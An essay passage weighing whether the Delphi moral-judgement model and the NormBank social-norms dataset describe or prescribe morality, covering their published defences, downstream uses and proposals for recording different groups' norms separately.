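Jiang and colleagues (2025) say that they release the Commonsense Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its judgements, and that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide to daily decisions. They respond to the suggestion that moral disagreement makes the whole project hopeless by citing research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between people's moral systems.

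The defence that judgements can be published without being endorsed, as pollsters do, suits a dataset better than it suits Delphi. A survey reports what share of respondents in a country gave a particular answer, whereas Delphi outputs "It's wrong" without saying who thinks so. Someone who knows how Delphi was trained can supply the missing context, but most visitors to the demo couldn't, and the publicity didn't help them. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2, 2021) introduced Delphi in its newsletter as "capable of suggesting moral judgments about any situation a user describes". Yet Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* quotes the researchers as saying that neither the model nor the demo was meant to give people moral advice.

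The human rights probe raises another difficulty for the descriptive defence. If Delphi were meant only to predict workers' judgements, an error would be an answer the workers wouldn't give. Jiang and colleagues instead counted it as an error when Delphi denied anyone a right in the Universal Declaration. They were right to do so, but this meant judging Delphi by a moral standard. Olson, in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that purely descriptive systems produce ethical outputs only if they "get lucky with ethical inputs". Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid are attempts to reduce this dependence on luck.

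Talat and colleagues still go too far when they say that providing an ethical judgement is normative regardless of context. A historian can report that Victorians thought something improper without telling anyone to avoid it. Delphi's output could likewise have read "most of these American workers would probably call this wrong", especially if its makers had kept the estimates of agreement in Social Chemistry 101. That wording would answer much of the objection for a human reader, but not when another program acts on the verdict, because the program would not take the qualification into account.

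### Does NormBank escape the objection?

Ziems and colleagues seem to have had this dispute in mind. They cite Talat and colleagues, chose neutral names for the labels, and state that nobody should use the norms for advice or personal guidance. Users must complete a data use agreement in which they confirm that they understand this and promise not to use the data for purposes such as mockery, discrimination or hate speech.

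NormBank's wording is only partly neutral. "Expected" can mean required as well as likely, and the name "taboo" in the released data removes much of the neutrality. The agreement is also easy to miss, because the Hugging Face copy displays the rows openly, its description file is empty, and its page doesn't mention an agreement.

Ziems and colleagues want NormBank to help assistants and robots behave appropriately, but this use can turn descriptions into rules. Suppose a robot in a library stays silent because a classifier labelled talking as unexpected. The label may have been a neutral description, but the robot's designer has made it a rule of conduct. No choice of words in the dataset could prevent this, and it would be fairer to hold the designer responsible than the worker who wrote the norm.

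NormBank better meets the demand for debate. Someone who objects to the row about earrings can find it, see that its only condition is that the person is a man, and propose a correction. This advantage largely disappears once a developer trains a classifier on the rows, because the classifier's output doesn't identify the rows that led to it.

### What people have used them for

Most recently, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) takes some of its test items from what appears to be the Commonsense Norm Bank. Using the judgements to study models avoids most of the problem of prescription, because they don't direct anyone's behaviour.

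In their 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues apply the Delphi model to hate speech detection and story writing. After further training on at most a few hundred hate speech examples, Delphi beat the best alternative by 4.05% on one benchmark and 5.81% on another. For the stories, GPT-2 proposed several next sentences and Delphi selected the most morally positive one. Human raters scored the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher than the strongest alternatives on kindness, fairness and similar qualities, with no loss in language quality.

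In both tasks, a rough sense of approval is useful and a mistake does limited harm. But in the story writer, Delphi's prediction acts as a prescription even though no one reads it as advice, because it determines which sentence appears. The same was true in 2022, when researchers used Delphi to steer agents away from harmful actions in text-based games and to make chatbots safer.

The best-documented uses of NormBank are still the experiments by Ziems and colleagues, who trained models on it to predict labels, to write constraints and as preparation for other tasks. They suggest turning it into benchmarks and extending it with workers from other cultures. They also suggest extending it in future decades, because they have no evidence on how quickly its norms will go out of date.

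### Recording more than one group's norms

Recruiting a more varied set of workers wouldn't be enough if the dataset still stored one answer for everybody. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of Americans and 10% of Indians think it fine to eat with the left hand. In a pool with equal numbers of each, 52.5% would call it fine. A majority vote would record the American answer, even though 90% of the Indian workers disagreed.

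The alternative is to keep the groups' answers separate, or to record the considerations that lead people to different verdicts. Jiang and colleagues point to the growing field of pluralistic value alignment, which aims to represent a wider range of values in AI systems. One example they cite, *Value Kaleidoscope* (2024), deals with the values, rights and duties that may apply to a situation and can conflict with one another. Its lead author, Taylor Sorensen, also worked on the 2025 Delphi article.

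NormBank could record several groups' norms without a new format, because it already has fields for country and religion. Its makers would need to recruit people who live in each country or practise each religion, and add a column showing which group each worker belongs to. Delphi's developers would have to collect judgements from each group and include the group in the model's input. A user could then ask what people in India think of eating with the left hand and compare the answer with the one for Americans.
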